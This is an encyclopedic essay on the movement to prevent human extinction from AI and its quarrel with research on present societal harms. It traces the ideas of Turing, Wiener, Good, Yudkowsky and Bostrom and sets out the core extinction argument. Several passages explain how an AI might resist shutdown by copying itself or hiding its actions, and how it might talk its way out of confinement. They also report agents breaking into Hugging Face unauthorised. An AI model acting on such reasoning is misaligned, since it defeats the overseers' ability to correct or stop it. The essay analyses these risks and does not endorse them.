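# The movement to prevent human extinction from AI, and its relation to the study of AI's societal harms

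## Two worries about AI and the words for them

The movement to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose network of researchers, donors, institutes and campaigners who believe that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. It started with a handful of people around 2000. A second field, with its own researchers and conferences, studies the harms that AI systems and the companies that make them cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Both groups criticise the same companies, and for years they have also criticised each other over which danger deserves attention.

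In September 2026 the disagreement reached a very large audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, resigned and explained why in a thread on social media. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduced the thread, in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in practically every intellectual field.

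About three weeks later, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru gave a very different account on American television. Gebru had co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she lost the job in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. (Time notes that she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.) According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she considers the warnings overblown and thinks "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to bind it. *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, from the Argentine news site MDZ, reports that she thinks a focus on future catastrophes only distracts from present harms.

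Coxon and Gebru are both critical of how OpenAI and Anthropic behave, but they disagree about what the danger is. Coxon thinks the companies are close to building something too powerful to control, while Gebru thinks they are selling faulty products as all-powerful ones.

### Naming the two sides

Coxon's side is usually called "AI safety" and Gebru's "AI ethics". *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out problems with both labels. Protecting people in the distant future is also an ethical position, so the word "ethics" doesn't apply only to Gebru's side. And a biased police program is a safety problem for the people whom the police stop because of it. The meaning of "AI safety" has also shifted over the years. Some people use it for work against extinction, some for the reliability of AI systems, and some for preventing any harm from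 AI.

"Long-term" and "near-term" are no better. Bias and inequality, the supposedly near-term problems, will be around for the foreseeable future. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who sympathizes with the people who fear extinction, wants to drop the terms because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years, perhaps by the end of the decade, which is too soon to call long-term (*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, 2024).

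Plainer names for the two are "the extinction strand" and "the societal-harms strand". The extinction strand is made up of the people and institutions most concerned that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, along with their arguments. The societal-harms strand is made up of those most concerned with what AI systems and their makers do to people now, along with their arguments. The word "strand" is deliberately loose, because neither has a formal membership and many people belong partly to each.

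### What each side fears

Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions from September 2026, gives job-application systems as one example of how AI can carry existing prejudice forward. An employer's managers might, for instance, have hired 40 of every 100 men who applied and 20 of every 100 equally qualified women. If a software firm trains a program on those records to predict whom the managers would hire, the program will tend to score men higher. This accurately predicts the managers' behaviour, and so repeats their prejudice. Deleting the entry for sex may not help much, because other entries, such as a women's college or a career break, carry some of the same information. If the firm then sells its program to hundreds of employers, one company's prejudice can spread across an industry, and a woman whom the program rejects may never learn why.

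The other case is an AI system that resists shutdown. Häggström explains the reasoning by distinguishing a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, from instrumental goals, which are steps on the way. A system much cleverer than its operators might have the final goal of maximising a factory's output. It would produce nothing while switched off, so almost any plan that keeps it running scores better than one in which the operators shut it down. If it plans well enough, it will find ways to keep running, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere or hiding what it is doing until nobody can stop it. It need not be malicious or fear death to do this. The same logic applies to acquiring money and computing power, which help with nearly any goal. The argument needs several more steps to reach human extinction, and Häggström grants that the theory is not as firmly established as a mathematical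 theorem.

The two cases differ in scale and in whether humans keep control. Humans lose control in the shutdown case, but in the hiring case they stay in charge throughout, which is a good part of the problem.

The extinction strand uses the word "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Solving that problem would fix the factory system, but it wouldn't help the rejected applicant if the employer intends to go on hiring as before. Bristow and colleagues also object that calling a biased hiring decision a mere "misalignment" is a euphemism, and that the word leaves out the question of whose wishes the system should follow when people want different things.

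People in the first strand fear more than extinction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so the term also covers outcomes in which people survive. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team around the same time as Coxon, fears that humanity could be "permanently disempowered" within a few years, according to Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*. Presumably, people would still be alive but would no longer make any important decisions. Bristow and colleagues note that people in the extinction strand often say "existential risk" when they mean extinction, while researchers on societal harms also apply "existential" to threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

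### Who gets hurt

Extinction would hurt everyone alive, and on some views most of the loss would be the people who would never be born. Effective altruism, a movement in moral philosophy, uses evidence and estimates of expected benefit to decide how to do the most good. It began with global poverty and has since become a main source of money and recruits for the extinction strand. Longtermism, another movement in moral philosophy, is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. If a person born in ten thousand years counts as much as a person alive today, and there could be vastly more people in the future than there are now, then even a small chance of extinction outweighs most other problems. But people can fear extinction without accepting longtermism, and Coxon's warning is about people alive today.

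Societal harms fall unevenly. The rejected applicant belongs to a group that already had less, and the people whom facial-recognition systems misidentify, or whom companies pay badly to label data, often do too. Bristow and colleagues describe the values behind the study of these harms as egalitarian or prioritarian (a prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off). They describe the values of the extinction strand as mainly utilitarian, aiming at the good of the greatest number. They quote the linguist Emily Bender's remark that members of the elite are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

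These values explain less of the disagreement than one might think. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than ten per cent. Ten per cent of eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths, which any egalitarian would take seriously. And a committed utilitarian who thinks the chance is practically nil could still work on the harms of hiring software. Bristow and colleagues call the likelihood of uncontrollable AI arguably one of the root differences between the two strands. In their account, the extinction strand thinks that continued progress will eventually make such systems possible, while the societal-harms strand thinks the prospect is negligible for the foreseeable future.

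### What counts as evidence

Researchers on societal harms can usually examine an existing system. They can run matched applications through the hiring program, for example, and compare the rejection rates. People worried about extinction have no past human extinction to study, so they argue from theory (as in the shutdown case), the pace at which AI systems improve, the judgement of people inside the laboratories, and incidents in which today's systems do on a small scale what they fear future systems will do on a large one.

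Even the movement's most alarmed members don't claim that current systems could cause human extinction. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," Coxon told CNN, as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He fears what comes after recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones in turn. People call a very fast version of this process an "intelligence explosion".

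Many critics see this as the weakness. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work with Google, asks in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* why the discussion centres on one future event instead of staying with the evidence. She recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman once considered GPT-2, a model that now seems quaint, too dangerous to release. Her point is strong against a figure like Hubinger's ten per cent, which is a personal estimate, since there are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. It is weaker against the whole position. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software, without alerting any human. Coxon calls this a warning shot. The event was real and shows that AI systems can act well outside what their makers authorised, though no break-in can settle whether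 a later system could defeat every human effort to stop it.

The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists took two insiders, Coxon and Hubinger, at their word because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that Coxon is well placed to say what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but that some of his other claims are speculative or beyond his expertise. That distinction seems right, and it applies to Hubinger too. His public agreement is good evidence that the fear inside Anthropic is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

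### What each side wants done

Coxon and Benton, who both belong to the extinction strand, consider social solutions. Coxon raises the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models. Benton wants companies to disclose their safety incidents and their progress towards self-improving AI, and he wants minimum safety standards, with independent guarantees that companies meet them. Both writers fit poorly with a common stereotype, which Bristow and colleagues describe and criticise, that the extinction strand looks for technical solutions and the societal-harms strand for social ones. The stereotype had some truth when the extinction strand worked mainly on alignment research.

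Gebru's remedies start from the harm AI has already done. She objects that the heads of AI companies lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. In a CNN interview summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she urges citizens to help decide which technologies to create, who should answer for them and what restrictions to impose. On this view, people can act against a discriminatory hiring program without waiting for a theory of superintelligent minds.

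The two strands have an underlying disagreement about how much choice the companies have. People in the societal-harms strand generally think developers could act differently and should be held accountable when they don't. Those in the extinction strand are more inclined to see developers as caught in a race. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic who also supported Coxon, explained that developers continue despite the risk partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe their rivals are less responsible. Hooker finds this unconvincing, arguing that a company cannot call for a halt and then exempt itself by claiming that only it is responsible enough to continue.

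Even so, Bristow and colleagues find that both groups want strong regulation, don't trust AI companies to police themselves, and support many of the same policy proposals.

### People and camps that do not fit

Many people hold both worries. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, considers the replacement of humans by a cleverer digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he also says that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström has tried to work in both fields, though he admits that he cares more about one of them. Marcus does not fit neatly into either strand. He thinks that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse.

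Others reject the concerns of both strands, or share them for reasons of their own. The map for 2026 in Texas Public Radio's guide includes these groups:

- Effective accelerationists want AI development to go faster, because they expect it to bring medical advances, growth and higher living standards. The "tech right" agrees and adds a nationalist reason, that regulation would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and the investor Marc Andreessen belong here.
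- The populist right, with Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson as its best-known voices, worries about jobs, child safety, the political power of technology companies and threats to traditional and religious values. Bannon wants to slow AI down, as Coxon does, but also to cut China off from American AI.
- People who regard AI as a "normal technology" think it powerful but reject utopian and dystopian accounts alike.

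The guide also separates "safetyists", who do research and campaign, from effective altruists, who provide the money. Its own examples contradict this distinction, because it lists Eliezer Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, though he co-founded a research institute and is one of the most prominent campaigners. Bristow and colleagues add other groups, including open-source developers and security professionals, and observe that both the political left and the right include people who fear uncontrollable AI and people who doubt the danger.

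### Two questions for the history

The societal-harms and extinction strands may have begun separately and met later. Bristow and colleagues trace the societal-harms strand to machine ethics, critical theory, the social study of science and research on algorithmic bias. They trace the extinction strand to mid-twentieth-century problems of control and, later, to a close-knit community devoted to existential risk. Outsiders easily assume a common origin. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms. Press accounts of a "schism" also imply a common origin, though Bender has called such talk ahistorical.

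The other dispute is over which strand overshadowed the other. Gebru's charge is an example of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention, money and regulation away from present harms. The charge comes mostly from the societal-harms side. Häggström expected each side to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that the demand came overwhelmingly from that side. He is himself a supporter of the side being accused.

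Whether the charge is true depends on what one measures, as Häggström explains. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, whatever one strand gains the other loses. But alarm about extinction might also increase the total. Suppose each strand starts with 50 units of attention, and a wave of alarm adds 30 for extinction and 20 for societal harms. The societal-harms strand now has 70 of the 150 units, 40 per cent more than before, but its share has fallen from 50 per cent to 47. Its members could truthfully say that the other side had overtaken them, even though they had gained attention themselves. The strands may also fare differently in newspapers, research funding, legislatures and the companies' own hiring, so one that dominates the headlines may have little effect on the law.

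## From early warnings to an organised cause, 1951–2009

### Forerunners without followers

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but thought that humans would still feel greatly humbled. Turing did not mention extinction in either passage, and he proposed no way of preventing what he described.

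Norbert Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined in more detail how things might go wrong. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the reassuring belief that a machine can only do what its makers have put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that analysed its past games and changed the weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

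He also worried that people might work out what a fast machine was doing only after it had finished, when it was too late for their criticism to be of any use. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The mistake would be worse with weapons, because a machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is very nearly what is now called the alignment problem, and the first institute to work on it was founded 40 years later.

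Wiener can also be counted as part of the societal-harms strand. Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener had been writing and lecturing about the social and ethical challenges of computers and automatic control since shortly after the Second World War.

The third forerunner, the statistician I. J. Good, had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good described recursive self-improvement, though not by that name, and called the result an "explosion". He thought it might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

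Good nevertheless wanted the machine built quickly. His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Barrat explains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good thought people faced so many hard problems, including war, pollution and the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could save them.

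In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also explained why an off switch might not be enough. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reproduces the passage, in which the machine recommends well-paid older men as its operators, who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots.

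Nobody seems to have taken up the proposal. The first organisation in the *Timeline of AI safety*, a detailed chronology of the field, dates from 2000. None of these men explained why, but there are some likely reasons. Computers were still weak, and Wiener rated the best chess programs as respectable amateurs. Turing and Wiener gave their listeners nothing specific to do, beyond Wiener's advice to imagine where new inventions might lead. And anyone who believed the opening line of Good's 1965 paper would have wanted to speed the work up. Good turned against that line in 1998, writing in a biographical note for an award ceremony that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud, and Barrat found it among Good's papers after his death.

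Much of the connection between these three and the later movement was drawn in hindsight. Muehlhauser, who compiled his timeline of early ideas while running the Singularity Institute, was looking for precursors. Jonah Sinick, a member of the movement, seems to have noticed Wiener's resemblance to its own writers only in 2013. Good is the exception, because the next writer in this history had read him.

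### Vinge and the transhumanists

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "singularity" to mean the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and humans can no longer follow events. If people could neither prevent nor confine the singularity, he wrote, one possible result was the "physical extinction of the human race".

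Vinge didn't think confinement would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each day for the captors would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to think, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also led to freedom.

His essay found readers among the transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. One group of them, the Extropians, had started an email list in 1991. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, names among its members the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school as a teenager and taught himself. According to Muehlhauser, many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published first came up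 on the list. The early archive is private, so it is hard to tell who first had each idea.

Most of the Extropians looked forward to superintelligence because they thought it might cure disease and let them live for centuries. They had not come together out of fear, but they were the first sizeable group to treat superintelligence as a practical matter and argue about it year after year.

One of those arguments survives from December 1998, when Yudkowsky was 19. Yudkowsky (1998) claimed that if something really was the moral thing to do, a superintelligence could be relied on to recognise this and do it. If it couldn't, he added, "we have a REAL problem". Bostrom agreed that this would be a problem, but he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent people are also very wicked.

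### The reversal at the Singularity Institute

On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. (It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in the 2010s.) The founders wanted to bring about superintelligence. The institute stated on its tax forms that its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

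Yudkowsky's own writings show that his views changed more slowly than in the journalist's version, in which he set out to build a god and then became frightened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that in 1997 he argued a superintelligence would be moral. On that view, nobody needs to worry about the machine's goals, and the main danger is delay, because every year without superintelligence is another year of disease and war.

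By June 2001 he had given up part of this. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he wrote that designers have to build benevolence into an AI, because its psychology need not resemble a human's. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quote his expectation that the first AI able to improve itself would have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". They conclude that he still seemed to think people could control such a machine if someone could make it friendly.

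Yudkowsky tested Vinge's point about confinement with a role-playing game. He played an AI locked in a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who could talk to the AI but was supposed to keep it in. The AI got out in March and July 2002 and again in 2005. This is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations and the volunteers came from his own circle. But if a human could talk his way out, it was harder to be sure that a much cleverer AI could not.

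He wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that the decisive moment came late that year, when he asked what his 1997 AI designs would have done if they had worked. He concluded that he had been planning a catastrophe.

Earlier documents support Yudkowsky's account, though he wrote it six years after the event and people tend to make their changes of mind sound neater than they were. The 1998 email shows that he held the belief he later renounced, and the 2001 paper shows that he had partly given it up by then. Burden et al. add that he considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete.

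The premise that changed was the one Bostrom had questioned in 1998, that intelligence brings good values with it. If it does not, a superintelligence will have whatever goals its makers happen to give it, and most goals are incompatible with human survival. The case for hurrying then becomes a case against it, because every advance in AI brings disaster closer unless somebody first works out how to specify the right goals. In 2004 Yudkowsky tried to specify them with "coherent extrapolated volition", which meant, roughly, that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. He offered it as a philosophy of design and left much open, including how much agreement was enough.

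The institute changed its aims more slowly than its founder did. Burden et al. find it unclear when the institute stopped trying to build advanced AI and turned to the dangers. The best indication may be its tax forms, which give the original mission until 2006 and a new one from 2007.

Yudkowsky had settled on his position by 2008. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" contains the movement's most repeated sentence: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..."

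He did not ask governments to stop AI research. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had suggested something similar in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000, a few months before the institute opened. The institute's staff thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, because advanced AI promised enormous benefits and an advantage over competitors. They hoped instead to get the design right. This is one reason the movement spent its first two decades largely on technical and philosophical problems and took up political campaigning late.

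### Bostrom and Oxford

Meanwhile, Bostrom was making the subject respectable. He had begun writing about existential risks by 2001, and his 2002 paper "Existential Risks" gave later researchers the term and its definition. He counted AI among several threats, such as nanotechnology, that might end humanity's progress towards a transhuman future.

A year later Bostrom published *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the source of the famous example of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, which resembles Wiener's bottle plant. The abstract opens by calling the ethical issues of superintelligence "quite distinct" from any that arise in current automation and information systems. One of the extinction strand's founding papers thus set aside the other strand's subject long before people in the two strands began to quarrel.

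He and Yudkowsky later addressed that subject in a chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It begins with problems of the near future, and its first example is a bank whose software appears to discriminate by race when it recommends mortgage applicants. They treated this as the first in a series of problems leading up to machines cleverer than people.

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, told him that James Martin was planning to pay for research on the future. Martin had made his money in information technology, had written more than 100 books, and lived on a private island in Bermuda. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. Ough repeats a story that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner, but warns that it is second-hand and that Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

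In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, but this was only enough to employ a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Sandberg.

In its early years the institute worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly with money from the European Union, and on whether it was possible to copy a human brain into a computer. It also studied catastrophes. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which covered asteroids, nuclear war and totalitarianism. The book included Yudkowsky's chapter, which gave a self-taught outsider a place in an academic collection. The institute turned more heavily to AI only in the early 2010s, as the technology began to improve.

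Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, was an early recruit who linked the cause to another movement, effective altruism. He had been looking at neglected diseases in poor countries and had pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, a graduate student then known as Will Crouch, and together they founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. Effective altruism, which grew out of this work, did not yet fund research on AI.

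### Blogs, summits and about twenty people

The cause gained standing through Oxford, but most of its early members found it online. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started a blog called Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. For long stretches he posted almost daily, mostly about how to think, including how to weigh evidence, change one's mind and notice when one is making excuses. LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009, grew out of his posts and became the home of the rationalist community.

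This was an unusual way to recruit. A reader might come for the essays on probability and stay for months before reaching the argument about AI. By then, Yudkowsky had taught them the habits of reasoning that the argument relies on. To a critic this looks like indoctrination, but the blog also published serious dissent. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky argued that a single project could race ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson argued that improvements would spread among many competitors. The institute later published the debate as a book.

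From 2006, the Singularity Institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, for serious discussion of the future of AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writer on the singularity, expected it in 2045 and, unlike the pessimists in these circles, looked forward to it. Many scientists took neither him nor the pessimists seriously. The British astronomer Martin Rees, who himself wrote a book about threats to civilisation, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe", and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be carried up to heaven.

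The group around Yudkowsky was tiny. In 2008 a recent graduate tried to contact him to ask why worrying about AI was a good use of a life, and then met a handful of his allies on a trip through the San Francisco Bay Area. One of them argued that AI mattered more than climate change. In 2009 the graduate, still unconvinced, stayed with the group for a few months, and eventually joined the Singularity Institute's staff. The graduate later remembered about twenty people in the South Bay, with many more commenting on the blogs. This is one person's rough count from memory, but it fits what else is known. The Oxford institute had begun with four researchers, most of them working on other subjects.

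The money came from a few wealthy people, nearly all of whom had grown rich from computers and the internet. Besides Martin, who gave to Oxford, they included Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supported the Singularity Institute at the start. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, as key funders in the years up to 2012.

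### Did AI companies invent the fear?

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction are older than today's leading AI companies. This rules out the belief, now held by many people, that the companies made up the threat to advertise their products as very powerful. Good wrote of "extermination" in 1959, and Vinge of "physical extinction" in 1993. The Singularity Institute opened ten years before DeepMind, the first of those companies, fifteen before OpenAI and twenty-one before Anthropic. By the time DeepMind started, the cause had two institutes, a forum, an annual conference and its own donors.

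People outside Yudkowsky and Bostrom's circle of friends also worried about AI. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of advanced AI at some length in a 2004 book on catastrophes, apparently without getting the idea from either of them.

Joy comes closest to fitting the accusation, since he co-founded a computer company. But he wanted to restrict the technologies he feared, which suggests that his warnings weren't meant to sell them.

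There is some evidence of influence in the other direction. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, commented on Yudkowsky's 2008 confession of folly.

This history does not rule out a weaker form of the charge, that companies exploit a fear they did not invent. Gebru's complaint about regulatory capture concerns what companies do with the idea now, so dates from before 2010 cannot settle it. The early history even lends the suspicion some support, since technology money funded the cause almost from the beginning and its first institute set out to build the kind of machine that its founder came to fear.

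## The argument that AI could cause human extinction

Between 2008 and 2014, a few writers turned half a century of scattered warnings into an argument that critics could examine step by step. It has five premises:

1. People will build machines far more capable than themselves.
2. High intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
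4. It is hard to give a machine exactly the goals we want it to have.
5. A machine that got far enough ahead could overcome all human opposition.

Bostrom's 2003 paper example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can illustrate each of them. Nobody expects a company to build this machine. Its goal is trivial to show that a disaster of this kind requires neither hatred nor ambition.

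The argument's conclusion is more cautious than its reputation suggests. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) interprets the central thesis of Bostrom's 2014 book as saying that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, meaning that it could well happen unless somebody prevents it.

### Machines more capable than people

The classic reason for expecting such machines is I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Good argued in 1965, in a passage Burden et al. quote, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better than people at designing machines.

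Whether an intelligence explosion would occur depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If a machine makes itself 10 per cent better, and each later round brings half the gain of the one before, its ability levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. If every round brings another 10 per cent, its ability doubles roughly every seven rounds. If the rounds also get shorter, the machine can surpass its makers very quickly. Bostrom thought in 2003 that going from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

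In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson doubted that one AI project could gain a sudden lead. He argued that progress comes mostly from many small improvements spread across the economy, and very little of it from an insight that a single team can keep to itself. A project that got ahead would still need to buy or copy most of what it used, and its rivals could copy it in turn. Yudkowsky countered that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet humans ended up with all the technology because they crossed some threshold a little earlier.

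So far Hanson looks right about competition, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is far ahead of the other. But neither company claims to have reached full recursive self-improvement, so the main question is still open. Even if Hanson is right, people could lose control to many competing machines as well as to one.

In the paperclip story, this step is harmless. A manufacturer has a program that runs its factory, the engineers let the program rewrite its own code, and it eventually becomes better than any human at engineering, business strategy and persuasion. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) complains that Bostrom takes superintelligence for granted and never explains how it would emerge. This is too harsh, since the first part of Bostrom's book describes several routes to superintelligence, including software that copies a human brain. However, describing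 these routes does not show that any of them would work.

### Intelligence without good values

Bostrom had already doubted that superintelligence implies morality. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed this doubt into the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The term "orthogonal" compares intelligence and goals to two axes of a graph at right angles, along which a point can move independently. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the decimals of pi.

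Some philosophers think that there are moral truths and that any fully rational being would be moved by them. Bostrom replies that even if they are right, a machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in this sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be very intelligent in how he plans around it. Similarly, the paperclip machine could reason expertly about moral philosophy and still go on making paperclips.

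Bostrom allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. Bostrom suspected that a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would be easier to build than one with human values, but he wrote this before companies trained AI on enormous amounts of human writing. Such training might give AI some human values, or only the ability to talk about them, and the thesis doesn't settle which. It undercuts the assumption that intelligence guarantees good goals, but the argument needs its other premises to show that AI is dangerous.

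### Different goals, similar means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. When he presented the paper in March 2008, his example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess (*AGI-08 Talk*, transcript, Omohundro, 2009). Like Häggström's factory system, the robot has reason to resist shutdown. It also has reason to break into other machines and copy itself. Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

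Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", and said that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom disliked the word, because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, he noted, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He preferred "instrumental convergence": agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost anything. Bostrom listed five:

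- self-preservation;
- keeping its present goal, because a future version with a different goal would work towards something else;
- greater intelligence;
- better technology;
- more resources, such as matter, energy and computing power.

The paperclip machine has reason to pursue all five. It buys more wire and electricity, stops its owners from giving it a more modest goal, and invents better factories. People might threaten it by switching it off, and their bodies are made of matter it could use.

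Giving an AI a modest goal would not necessarily make it safe. Bostrom imagined a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could not be certain that it had counted correctly or that every clip met the specification. If further checks had no downside and it preferred no other action, it would keep checking, and acquiring resources for the checks, without end.

Grba objects that nothing would lead software to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. That is true, but neither Omohundro nor Bostrom claimed otherwise. They describe domination as a means to another goal, such as making paperclips or playing chess.

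A more serious difficulty is that the argument seems to assume a machine that always chooses whatever action scores highest on a fixed measure. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would turn themselves into such machines, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent loses little by keeping inconsistent preferences if it never meets anyone able to exploit them. Burden et al. point out that people are intelligent without obviously maximising anything. A machine that did a reasonable job and then stopped would have much weaker reasons to seize power, but whether companies will build such machines is an open question.

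### Saying what we mean

Giving the paperclip machine a better goal may not solve the problem, because a machine can satisfy the words of an instruction in a way that nobody wanted. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence*, excerpted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by being helpful, charming and profitable. When it becomes more intelligent, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more effective.

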